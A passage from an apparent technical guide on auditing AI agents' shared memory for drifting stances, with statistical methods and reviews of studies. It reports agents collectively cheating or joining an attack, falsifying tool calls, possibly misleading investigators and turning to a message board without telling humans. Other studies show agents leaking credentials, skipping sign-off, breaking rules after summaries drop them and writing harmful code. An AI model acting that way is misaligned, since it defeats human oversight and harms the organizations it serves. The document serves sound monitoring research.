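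Another search looked for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six real cases in all the transcripts, and none of those agents told a human. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead and treated the board as a reasonable authority. This resembles a shared stance on human oversight, although the search can't show whether the board created that stance.

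METR reports that the analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, as about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small tests. But of 100 messages drawn at random, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to a likely agent.

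A larger obstacle to explaining the shared behavior is that about 95% of the agents used the same internal research model. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but that figure measures only how they acted. One researcher suggested that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR also observed that agents understood very terse messages at once, possibly because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. METR had transcripts only from agents that had used the board, so it had no comparison group. It could not run the comparison afterwards because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research access.

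An auditor can sometimes tell from the transcripts whether an agent copied a habit or invented it independently. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one for its own reasons, apparently without having seen the first. METR considers this a parallel invention, as one would expect from two copies of the same model with the same problem. Later, an agent opened another agent's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made one for itself. In that case, the habit spread through the board. An auditor can make the same check in the purchasing store by finding out whether an agent first skipped sign-off before or after it received a note recommending that.

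## Testing behavior on saved copies of the store over time

The auditor measured the 8-point effect in the purchasing example on a copy of the store from a single day. The effect may have been there for a year, or it may be growing every month, which would be more urgent. Counting how often agents skipped sign-off each month can't reliably show which, because that count also changes when the work changes. If suppliers start sending quotes that expire within hours, agents may skip sign-off more often in October than in July, regardless of what is in the notes.

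Al-Tawaha and colleagues demonstrated this problem with real email. They gave agents the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the American energy company, with 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, and kept a running total of unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information or made commitments the agent had no authority to make. The total rose for agents with memory, but it also rose for an agent without any. Enron was approaching collapse, so the volume of email was surging and its subjects were becoming more sensitive. A running total also rises even when the error rate is constant. The agents with memory committed more violations than the one without, but these totals can't show whether growing memory made them less safe.

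### Freezing the store

Their solution was to keep the test questions the same and vary only how much the agent had stored. The procedure has five steps:

1. Clear the agent's memory and replay the first $\ell$ interactions from the stream, so that the memory holds what the agent would have stored by that point.
2. Freeze the memory, so that the agent can read it but can't add to it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of probes and record its responses.
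4. Run each probe again with no memory, using the same model and settings.
5. Repeat all this with a larger $\ell$.

Without the second step, the agent's answer to one probe could be in memory when the next probe arrives. The fourth step identifies probes that produce unsafe responses even without memory.

For a memory design $a$ and a probe $x$, Al-Tawaha and colleagues set $U_a(x,\ell)$ to 1 if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. Otherwise it is 0. The memory-induced violation rate over a set of probes $T$ is

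$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x,\ell)$$

If 12 of 40 probes meet all three conditions, the rate is 0.3.

An auditor looking for a stance can use the same frozen copies and fixed probes, but it makes sense to replace $U$ with the effect $\Delta$, measured at each date using neutral notes for comparison. $U$ counts the probes where memory did harm and ignores those where it helped. In the ablation of the purchasing store, 22 probes changed towards skipping sign-off and 6 changed the other way, so counting only the 22 would give 11%, although the net effect was 8 points. The requirement for matching content is also too strict, because a leaning that comes from many harmless notes has no single passage to match.

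The auditor also can't rebuild the store by replaying old work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a recorded stream to replay, but purchasing agents would write different notes if they repeated four months of orders. The organization therefore has to save copies as it goes along. Each copy should include the search index and settings, and if retrieval favors recent notes, the test software has to set its clock to the date of the copy. The auditor should then test every copy with the same model and prompt. The results show how today's agents would act on July's notes, which may differ from how agents acted in July if the organization has changed models since.

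Choosing probes by their results on one copy of the store can create a false trend. Suppose the auditor selects orders on which agents skipped sign-off with October's notes. Some of those skips will have happened by chance and will tend to recur less often with any other copy, so October will look worse than the earlier months. Al-Tawaha and colleagues faced a similar risk because one of their probe sets contained only inputs that had caused a violation in a pilot run. They also used a randomly chosen set, which showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

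### What happened as memory grew

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran their main experiments on Enron mailboxes and two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. They tested eight memory designs with 40 probes at each checkpoint, every 200 interactions.

Violations generally became more common as memory grew, but the rates depended heavily on the memory design. On the artificial streams, rates reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that keep material for a long time and search all of it by meaning. Rates stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that keeps only the latest items. Designs that often retrieve summaries tended to have higher rates than those that retrieve the original text. Rates were lower for the Enron mailboxes, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but showed the same pattern. These figures apply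 to the chosen probes, so they don't estimate how often an office assistant would make such mistakes in ordinary work.

They are also probably too high. A language model judged the responses, and a person checked 855 pairs of responses with and without memory. The judge had labeled 161 of these pairs as memory-induced violations. The person agreed with only 81 of these labels, though the judge missed no violations. For the registrar's office, only 29% of these labels were correct.

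Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are upper bounds but argue that the judge's errors can't create a false trend, because none of the types of error they found depends on the length of memory. This may not hold, because the judge made more false alarms when an agent had memory. Among responses that the person considered safe, it flagged 35 of 772 without memory (about 5%) and 112 of 678 with memory (about 17%). The false-alarm rate could rise further as memory grows. For example, the judge sometimes treated a student's own records as somebody else's, and it has more chances to make that error when the agent retrieves more records. Checking the judge separately at early and late checkpoints would show whether the rate rises.

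The order of the material seems to have mattered less than its content. The researchers kept the amount of memory the same and shuffled the stream, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then one interaction at a time. The upward trend persisted after both shuffles, although the rate for MemTree, a design that arranges memories in a tree, dropped substantially after the second. Shuffling would reveal less about a store with write-back. Agents may have written October's notes only because they had read July's, and October's notes would still be in the store after shuffling.

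Another experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents work inside a user's computer and keep notes in plain text files. In each of 20 software development tasks, the agent had a note from an earlier session describing a workflow that could expose a credential, such as a password. The researchers added between 0 and 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless notes about unrelated development work. They then searched the agent's replies, files and tool log for the exact credential, so they didn't need a judge.

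Exposure became more frequent with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the unsafe behavior. These results support the general trend, but the numbers are small.

Safety instructions may lose some of their effect as memory grows, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues also suggest that routine notes about configurations make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all the added notes were about similar work. If the purchasing store grew from 2,000 notes in July to 5,000 in October, each month's neutral notes would therefore have to match the amount of material agents received from that month's copy.

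The researchers also built a monitor that predicts a violation before the agent responds. It compares the names and details in the request with those in the retrieved notes, and uses other information such as each note's age. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. But its F1 scores were only 0.692 and 0.573, which imply that roughly 54% and 40% of its warnings were correct. This could be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without memory. The monitor is less suited to finding a stance, because it looks for mismatches such as one patient's records in a reply to another. The phrase "Worth doing whenever approval looks slow" contains no name or detail that would look out of place in a purchasing task.

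### From memory's influence to a leaning

Many of the violations in this study involved leaked or outdated facts. In one example, a student asked about graduating in May 2024, and the agent confirmed an approval for December 2023 because an old note mentioned that date. The memory clearly influenced the agent, but the error doesn't show that the agent favored any position.

Some cases look closer to a stance on sign-off. Among the responses written with memory, the person checking the judge found 64 authorization violations, about as many as the 62 breaches of confidentiality. In one published example, a student asked the registrar's office to confirm that a course waiver was fully approved. The agent confirmed it and claimed to have updated the records. However, it had retrieved an earlier message approving the waiver, so it may only have repeated a stored decision. Evidence of a leaning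 would be stronger if the agent also approved waivers for students the store had never mentioned.

A probe for a stance should therefore be a task whose answer the agent cannot copy from the store. A suitable task would be an order from a new supplier for a product the organization has never bought, where the agent can either request sign-off or proceed. If the store changes the agent's choices in the same direction on several such tasks, the auditor has evidence of a leaning. Dabas and colleagues met this condition fairly well, since a memory that a user skims novels contains no value for a tool setting.

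Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report results that look more like a leaning. They had a coding agent summarize strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without memory and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Strategies from routine programming seem to have changed how the agent handled a quite different decision. But the researchers did not test neutral text of the same length, so the content of the strategies may not have been responsible.

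In another of their experiments, the memory contained past actions and the feedback they received. A customer-service agent could learn from this that refunds earn good ratings, and then offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models followed what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the organization, more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the result shows that agents can generalize from a slanted record, but not how often they produce such records themselves.

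Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. That is close to the design an auditor needs, but with ten queries, a single changed answer moves the rate by 10 percentage points.

The content of the memory can also affect which way behavior changes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents as they accumulated records of both harmless and harmful tasks. Records of carrying out harmful tasks gradually biased agents towards unsafe actions, while records of refusing them reduced the risk but made agents less useful. Both results would not easily be explained by agents generally becoming less careful because they had more to read. The agents in these experiments learned from their own experience, not from a store shared between teams.

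If an agent starts to skip sign-off on a probe between two copies, the auditor can replay the case to look for the note responsible. *DriftGuard* rewrites a note to remove the suspected directive but keep the harmless facts, rather than leaving out the whole note. It then runs the agent to the end with each version, starting just before the agent acts. It repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote to reduce the influence of chance. Each retrieved note needs its own set of runs, so this is practical for a handful of probes but not for all 200. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean the effect of an adversarial or misleading note, even if nothing changes gradually.

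### Reverting the instructions but keeping the notes

An organization that finds a problem will often change the system prompt first. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that minor adjustments to a prompt can produce consistent differences in agents' behavior. But restoring the old prompt doesn't remove notes that agents wrote under the new one, so agents may not go back to their earlier behavior.

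Suppose the purchasing organization added the line "Keep orders moving" to every agent's prompt in July and removed it in September. The auditor runs the same 200 probes in four conditions:

| Prompt | Notes | Agents skip sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Copy from before the change | 7% |
| **With the added line** | October copy | 18% |
| **Original** | October copy | 14% |
| **Original** | October copy with stance notes replaced by neutral ones | 6% |

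The share of the change that remains after the organization restores the prompt is

$$H = \frac{r_{\text{reverted}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{before}}} = \frac{14 - 7}{18 - 7} \approx 0.64$$

A value of 0 would mean that agents had returned to their earlier behavior, and 1 would mean that restoring the prompt had made no difference. Here, nearly two thirds of the increase remains.

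To show that the notes carry a stance, the auditor needs the last row as well as the ratio. Skipping falls to 6% when neutral notes replace the stance notes, so the stance notes explain the remaining increase. If the last row had been 13%, $H$ would still be 0.64, but most of the increase would have some other cause, such as the greater length of the October notes. Restoring the prompt and the old copy of the store together wouldn't help, because that only recreates the first condition, so skipping would return to 7% apart from random variation.

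Counting a specific choice, such as whether the agent requested sign-off, is more informative than measuring the overall difference between two responses. Software can easily calculate an overall difference, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but the result doesn't show how they differ. A response could be far from the original because the agent skipped sign-off, or because a store full of short notes led it to write a shorter answer. If every altered condition is about equally far from the original, $H$ will be close to 1 even if no stance has survived. The ratio is also very unstable when the original change was small, so the auditor should always report the rates as well.

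### Measures of behavioral drift

An organization may prefer to monitor its agents continuously and run probes only when something looks wrong. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for this purpose. It combines 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency of responses, with a weight of 0.30: similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning steps, and calibration of confidence.
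- Use of tools, with a weight of 0.25: which tools agents choose, in what order, and with what settings.
- Coordination, with a weight of 0.25: agreement between agents, efficiency of handoffs, and whether agents keep to their roles.
- Limits on behavior, with a weight of 0.20: length of outputs, new kinds of error, and how often people have to intervene.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The software averages the measures within each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight, and adds up the results to get an index. It uses a rolling window of 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

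Rath's results come entirely from simulation, although the paper sometimes refers to "our data". Rath simulated 847 workflows with the supposed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and projected that drift would reduce task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and that systems with explicit long-term memory would be more stable than those that rely on conversation history. These projections follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence about how often real agents drift. Observed behavior doesn't support the weights or the threshold of 0.75 either.

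The index would also be poor at detecting a stance on sign-off. Suppose human intervention changes so much that its stability score falls to 0 while the other 11 measures stay at 1. The index falls by a third of 0.20, to about 0.93. If the choice and order of tools also score 0, because agents no longer call the tool that requests approval, the index is still about 0.77, too high to trigger an alarm. A system with harmless changes in many measures could score lower.

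Most of these measures also depend on what work arrives, which was the same problem with the Enron mailbox. An invoice team may use different tools in October only because a supplier has changed its billing format. Some of the measures could still be useful if the auditor applies them to fixed probes on saved copies. For example, the order of tool calls would show whether an agent now commits to a supplier before asking for approval.

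### Estimating the trend

Suppose the auditor has copies of the purchasing store from the first day of July, August, September and October. The same 200 probes, compared with matching neutral notes each time, give effects of 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. Numbering the months $t = 1$ to 4, with an average of $\bar t = 2.5$, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,\hat\Delta_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2} = \frac{-1.5(1) - 0.5(3) + 0.5(5) + 1.5(8)}{5} = 2.3$$

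The effect of the stance therefore grew by about 2.3 points a month. If each monthly effect has a standard error of 2.6 points, as in the earlier ablation, and the four errors are independent, then

$$SE(\hat b) = \frac{2.6}{\sqrt 5} \approx 1.16$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4.6 points a month. The four numbers appear to climb steadily, and the effect is probably growing, but the evidence only barely rules out zero growth.

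A spreadsheet's regression function would give a much narrower interval, from about 1.6 to 3.0, because it estimates the error from how far the four points lie from the line, and here they lie very close to it. It does not account for the uncertainty in each point, which is an estimate from 200 probes. If the errors were independent and as large as 2.6 points, the four estimates would fit a line this closely only about 2% of the time. The close fit could be luck, but the estimates may also share some of their error, which is plausible because they use the same probes.

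Shared errors can make the slope more certain. If the chosen probes are unusually tempting, they may raise all four effects by the same amount, which leaves the slope unchanged. The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate a separate slope for each probe, using the difference between the real and neutral conditions in each month. The average of the 200 slopes is again 2.3, and the variation among them gives a standard error that accounts for the shared errors.

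Trends for individual teams are much harder to estimate. With 50 probes per team and independent errors, the interval for one team's slope would be about ±4.6 points a month, so even growth of 4 points a month could go undetected. An auditor will need several hundred probes per team to tell whether the stance is spreading from the ordering team to the others.

For a fixed number of runs, testing only the first and last copies gives a more precise estimate of the slope. Using 400 independent probes in July and 400 in October would reduce the standard error of the slope from 1.16 to about 0.87. But the auditor would not know what happened in August and September. A steady rise could come from agents reading and adding to each other's notes, whereas a sudden jump would point to a single event, such as a scheduled rewriting of the store. Even four monthly copies may not distinguish a steady rise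 from a jump when each month's effect is this uncertain. If the organization knows when it rewrote the notes, the auditor can learn more from copies saved just before and just after that date.

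## Tracking changes in the text of the store

Testing agents on four monthly copies of the purchasing store takes at least 1,600 runs, with 200 probes in two conditions each month. Comparing the text of the copies takes much less compute, so an auditor can do it every week and run the probes only when something has changed. But a text comparison can't show whether agents act on the changes.

### What to save

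A snapshot is a saved, read-only copy of the store at one date. To be useful for later comparisons, it should include:

- the full text of every note, with an identifier that stays the same when the text changes
- the author, the time, and the source, such as the session or document behind the note
- every edit and deletion since the last snapshot, including notes that agents wrote and deleted in between
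- every summary, together with the notes or records it replaced
- the number of times retrieval delivered each note
- the versions and settings of the models that write and summarize notes, and of the retrieval software.

The software should record each note's author and source, because the text of a note is not reliable evidence of either. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes agents at his workplace that share a store of documents. While reading one agent's reasoning, he saw a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent couldn't tell where the line came from, though an earlier agent had apparently put it in the store. This is one person's account, but an auditor could easily mistake such a note for an approved policy.

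The originals matter because two different histories can produce the same summary, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. For example, someone who reads only the summary "Sign-off takes about four days" can't tell whether it came from forty notes about delays, or from forty notes about delays and ten about faulty orders that a manager stopped.

Version numbers may not be enough to recreate the retrieval software. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded the responses of 59 software tools that agents use, then repeated the same requests after 24 hours and after 22 days. In between, four of the servers needed reinstalling. Reinstalling the recorded versions changed the behavior of three more tools. Keeping a working copy of the retrieval software with each snapshot is therefore safer.

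### Version histories in current products

At least two current products keep version histories. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a record that gains an entry whenever a note changes. Each entry shows whether the change created, modified or deleted the note, when it happened, and which session, person, service account or API key (a program's access credential) made it. For an agent's change, the entry names the session but not the person who started it, so the auditor has to look that up. Deleting a note doesn't remove its entries, but deleting the whole store does. Customers can also redact an entry, which blanks its text.

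An update that leaves a note unchanged adds no entry to the history, so the history can't show how often agents confirmed a note. According to i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory*, there is no dedicated restore function, so people have to write old text back as an ordinary update. An auditor who looks only at dates could then mistake an old note for a new one.

Google's Memory Bank saves a revision each time a memory is created or modified, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. Revisions are on by default, but customers can turn them off. A revision can hold both the newly extracted facts and the text the software produced by merging them with the existing memory. Having both is especially useful for an audit because it shows what the merging changed.

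Memory Bank's revisions also expire, and *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!* reports that customers have 48 hours to recover a deleted memory. Customers can also set memories to expire automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, so a note may disappear even though nobody judged it wrong. With either product, an organization that wants to compare the store's contents in October and January should export its own snapshots, particularly since Anthropic guarantees older versions for only 30 days.

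### Comparing two snapshots

The simplest way to compare two snapshots is to list their differences. Software matches the notes by identifier, sorts them into added, deleted, edited and unchanged, and marks the altered words. The auditor then reads the changes, starting with the notes that agents receive most often. Inhar (2026) gives a theoretical reason for that order in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*: the expected effect of an update on an agent's behavior depends on how likely retrieval is to select the updated part.

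A list of differences between two snapshots shows exactly what changed, such as the removal of the words "for orders below €500". But it is of little use after a bulk rewrite. If a scheduled process replaces 5,000 notes with 3,000 that have new identifiers, the list will contain 5,000 deletions and 3,000 additions. Software can match each new note to the old notes closest in meaning, but some matches will be wrong. People may also overlook deletions. If an agent deletes the only note about a faulty order that a manager stopped, nothing in the newer snapshot will indicate that a note is missing.

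The auditor can also train a classifier to tell old notes from new ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes this method and reports tests of it on images. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 notes from July's snapshot and 1,000 that agents have written since. The auditor trains the classifier on half of each group, then uses it to label the remaining notes as old or new. If the two groups didn't differ, about half the labels would be correct. If 540 of the 1,000 labels are correct, the text has almost certainly changed, because random guessing would get at least that many right only about 0.6% of the time.

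Trivial clues can make this test useless. If the notes contain dates, the classifier can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the dates alone, so the auditor should remove dates and order numbers first. Near-copies of a note should all go into the same half, because otherwise the classifier can recognize notes it has already seen. When the classifier does better than chance, Rabanser and colleagues recommend looking at the examples it most confidently assigns to the new group. These examples may suggest to an auditor what has changed.

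Like the search for unnamed stances, the test is weak when a stance is rare. If the only difference is a stance in 4% of the new notes, even the best possible classifier could be right only 52% of the time, and the auditor would need several thousand test notes to distinguish that from chance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two collections of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each note. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the embeddings of the old notes and $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ those of the new ones. Rabanser and colleagues give this estimate:

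$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

The function $\kappa(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma)$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The formula adds the average similarity among old notes to the average similarity among new notes, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new notes. If these averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.59, the result is $0.62 + 0.60 - 2(0.59) = 0.04$.

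To check whether chance alone could easily produce a value of 0.04, the auditor pools all the notes, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and repeats the calculation perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the splits give 0.04 or more, the text has probably changed.

The result depends on the embeddings. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that such tests can give different results for different representations of the same data. The auditor has to embed both snapshots with the same model, since changing the model would itself create a distance. "Always get sign-off first" and "Never wait for sign-off first" may have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject, so the distance could be small even if the attitude has reversed. The calculation takes much more computation for large collections, because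 it compares every note with every other.

Comparing how the notes use one term may be more informative. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) applies MMD and other distances to the embeddings of a single term in scientific texts from two periods. An auditor could do the same with "sign-off" in the July and October notes, which would exclude most changes in other subjects.

All of these comparisons detect change, whether or not it involves a stance. Suppose the purchasing organization starts to buy medical supplies in September, and agents add 600 notes about sterile packaging. The list of differences grows by 600 notes, the classifier easily recognizes the new ones, and the MMD rises, but attitudes to sign-off may be unchanged. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) describes a similar problem in language processing, where the size of a change in text does not reliably show how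 much it matters. The auditor can reduce the problem by comparing notes about the same type of task.

### Following one leaning over time

In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the best way to detect a change was to run an existing classifier on both samples and compare its outputs. For an auditor looking for a particular stance, the obvious choice is the stance classifier. The share of text it flags is also a single number that the auditor can track from month to month.

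Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the notes in a snapshot that the organization has approved. Each month, the auditor runs the same classifier on a random 400 of the notes that agents wrote or changed that month. Sampling only these notes reveals a shift sooner, because the older notes in the store would dilute it. If nothing has changed, the monthly share should vary around 5% with a standard deviation of

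$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.0109$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. A control chart plots each month's share and raises an alarm if it crosses a fixed limit, often three standard deviations from the baseline. Here the upper limit is $5 + 3(1.09) \approx 8.3\%$.

A control chart considers each month separately, so several moderately high months in a row may never trigger it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

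$$z_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{\sigma}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $p_t$ is the flagged share in month $t$, $p_0$ is the baseline, and $S_0 = 0$. Subtracting the allowance $k$, here 0.5, every month keeps small random excesses from building up. The auditor investigates when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold, here 4.

| Month | Flagged share | Standard deviations above baseline ($z_t$) | Cumulative sum ($S_t$) |
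|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 8% | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 8% | 2.75 | 4.92 |

The control chart never raises an alarm because 8% is below 8.3%. The cumulative sum raises one in month five, when it reaches about 4.9. The sum was last at zero in month two, which suggests that the change began around month three, so the auditor should start with the notes from that month.

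The cumulative sum has the greatest advantage over the control chart when changes are small and lasting. If the share rose permanently by one standard deviation, the control chart would take about 44 months on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative sum about eight. But this cumulative sum would also raise more false alarms, about one every 340 months if nothing changed, compared with one every 740 for the chart's upper limit. These figures assume that only random sampling moves the share. In practice, the work also varies from month to month, so false alarms will be more common.

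The baseline has to be accurate. If the true starting share were 6%, the same five months would bring the cumulative sum to only about 2.4. The auditor should therefore classify the whole approved snapshot rather than a sample. Larger monthly samples also help. If agents write 1,000 notes a month and the classifier labels them all, the limit on the chart falls to about 7.1%, and the 8% in month four exceeds it.

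An alarm means only that the classifier is flagging more notes. With the error rates measured earlier for the purchasing store, flagged shares of 5% and 8% correspond to true shares of about 0% and 4%. But the flagged share would also rise if agents wrote more notes of a kind the classifier often mislabels, such as notes about negotiating tactics. So people should label a fresh sample after an alarm before concluding that the stance has spread.

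### How summaries change a store without new events

A store can change its leaning even in a week when agents do no work, because the software may rewrite existing notes. A note might go through these versions:

- "Ms Okafor asked us to hurry the March toner orders, all of them below €500."
- "Ms Okafor likes orders to move quickly."
- "Keep orders moving quickly."

Each version is a fairly reasonable shortening of the previous one. But the first rewrite drops the €500 limit and the second drops Ms Okafor's name, which leaves a rule for every agent. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarizing discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first, and those details often define the scope of a preference. Dabas and colleagues observed the last of these steps in memory software.

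Rewriting can also favor common events over rare ones. *Use and Disuse* follows two memories of an agent that does simulated household tasks. Later tasks supported a method for using a desk lamp, and it survived as general knowledge. The memory of a single episode with a remote control at first included the remote's destination, then shrank to one item in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost its details. This may be sensible for household tasks, but in the purchasing store, rewriting could preserve "approvals take days", which happens constantly, and lose the one occasion when an approval stopped a fraudulent invoice.

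*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) measured how repeated rewriting damages an agent's memory. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles, all of which it could solve without memory. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. The paper found that rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so that a lesson from one kind of task misleads the agent on another.

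In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues varied what the model could do during an update. Accuracy was 43% when it could rewrite existing lessons, 50% when it could only add new ones, and 70% when it could only add new ones and couldn't see the old. Keeping the original records without any lessons gave 77%. Zhang and colleagues consider rewriting the most damaging step, but hiding the old lessons produced a larger gain than forbidding rewriting. Early mistakes may therefore spread by influencing later lessons, even if nobody edits the old text. These experiments measured puzzle-solving, so they show that repeated updates can distort lessons, but not that the distortion leans in any particular direction.

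The evidence about rules is more direct. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) examines compaction, in which software replaces older parts of an agent's session with a summary to save space. A 2026 opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that in the study's test of 1,323 episodes, agents broke rules more often after compaction.

Each episode began with a rule, continued with a long series of harmless tasks, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Five of the nine rules were ordinary company policies, including a $100 limit on purchases, and four were safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each rule three times on seven models in seven conditions, which gives the 1,323 episodes. Software checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, so the main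 result didn't depend on a language model's judgment.

The comparison that Mint reported uses only two of the seven conditions, with 189 episodes each. No agent broke the rule when it was in full view, but after one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. The other conditions left out the rule, simulated an attack or tested a remedy. The rate after compaction varied from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but these figures are rough because each model had only 27 episodes. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies and by 6 for safety norms. For the purchase limit, they rose by 43 points.

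Agents seem to break rules because the summary omits them. Across five models, in episodes with compaction or an attack, agents never broke a rule that a language model judged to have survived in the summary, but they broke 38% of the rules it judged lost. Chen then tested GLM-5.1 directly. It broke no rules in a long session without compaction, so length alone is unlikely to explain the violations. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back.

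Rule violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. In a test with the five company policies, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it had written its own summaries, but in 53% when DeepSeek had written them. An organization that changes only its summarizing model could therefore see a change in conduct across all its teams. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which rose to 78% after four rounds.

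Chen deliberately used short summaries, and tighter limits led to more violations, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. The episodes also involved a single agent's session, with no shared store. An agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily have a stance against it. When agents never received a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes because it was the natural way to complete the request. Still, a purchasing agent that has lost the sign-off rule may place the same orders as one that has acquired a stance against it.

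Summaries of real coding sessions show a similar pattern in what they leave out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and used a language model to check whether each survived the next summary. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall: 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. When a different model did the checking, the overall loss was 24.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the purchasing store, "order forty pumps" would probably survive a summary more often than "don't commit before the manager replies".

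Salle and colleagues also gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the increase may also come from differences between models, because only some needed many summaries and they varied greatly in how many rules they dropped.

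Avoiding summaries doesn't solve the problem either. In a guide for developers, OpenAI lists a lower risk of "summary drift" as an advantage of dropping older material instead, but warns that important constraints can then vanish abruptly. In Chen's tests, dropping the oldest material led to more violations than ordinary summaries did (38% compared with 26%), while a method that always kept the oldest message led to none. Chen also eliminated violations in the main test by keeping the rules outside the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. This protects only rules that somebody has written down, so it wouldn't stop a new stance from forming in the other notes.

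### Choosing the baseline

An auditor who compares each month only with the previous one can miss a large but slow change. Suppose the flagged share rises by one percentage point a month, from 5% to 15% in ten months. With 400 notes in each sample, the difference between two consecutive months would have to exceed about 4.6 points to cross a three-sigma limit. A one-point rise is far below that, and each month's higher share becomes the next month's baseline. Averaging the previous three months doesn't help much, since the new share is only two points above that average. If the auditor compares every month with the original 5% instead, the limit is 8.3%, and the share crosses it in the fourth month of the rise.

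The text comparisons have the same weakness. A classifier that can't tell September's notes from October's may easily tell January's from October's. The remedy is to compare every new snapshot with a fixed one that the organization has approved. According to *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), methods for detecting changes in a neural network's input similarly often test new data against one original sample.

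If the stance was already in the store when the organization approved the snapshot, it will be part of the baseline for every later comparison. Before approval, people should therefore label a sample of the notes, check the result against the written mandate, and run the ablation. The auditor should also compare random halves of the approved snapshot with each other to see how much the measures vary when nothing has changed. *ProbeID* similarly sends each request three times at the start and counts only later differences that exceed this initial variation.

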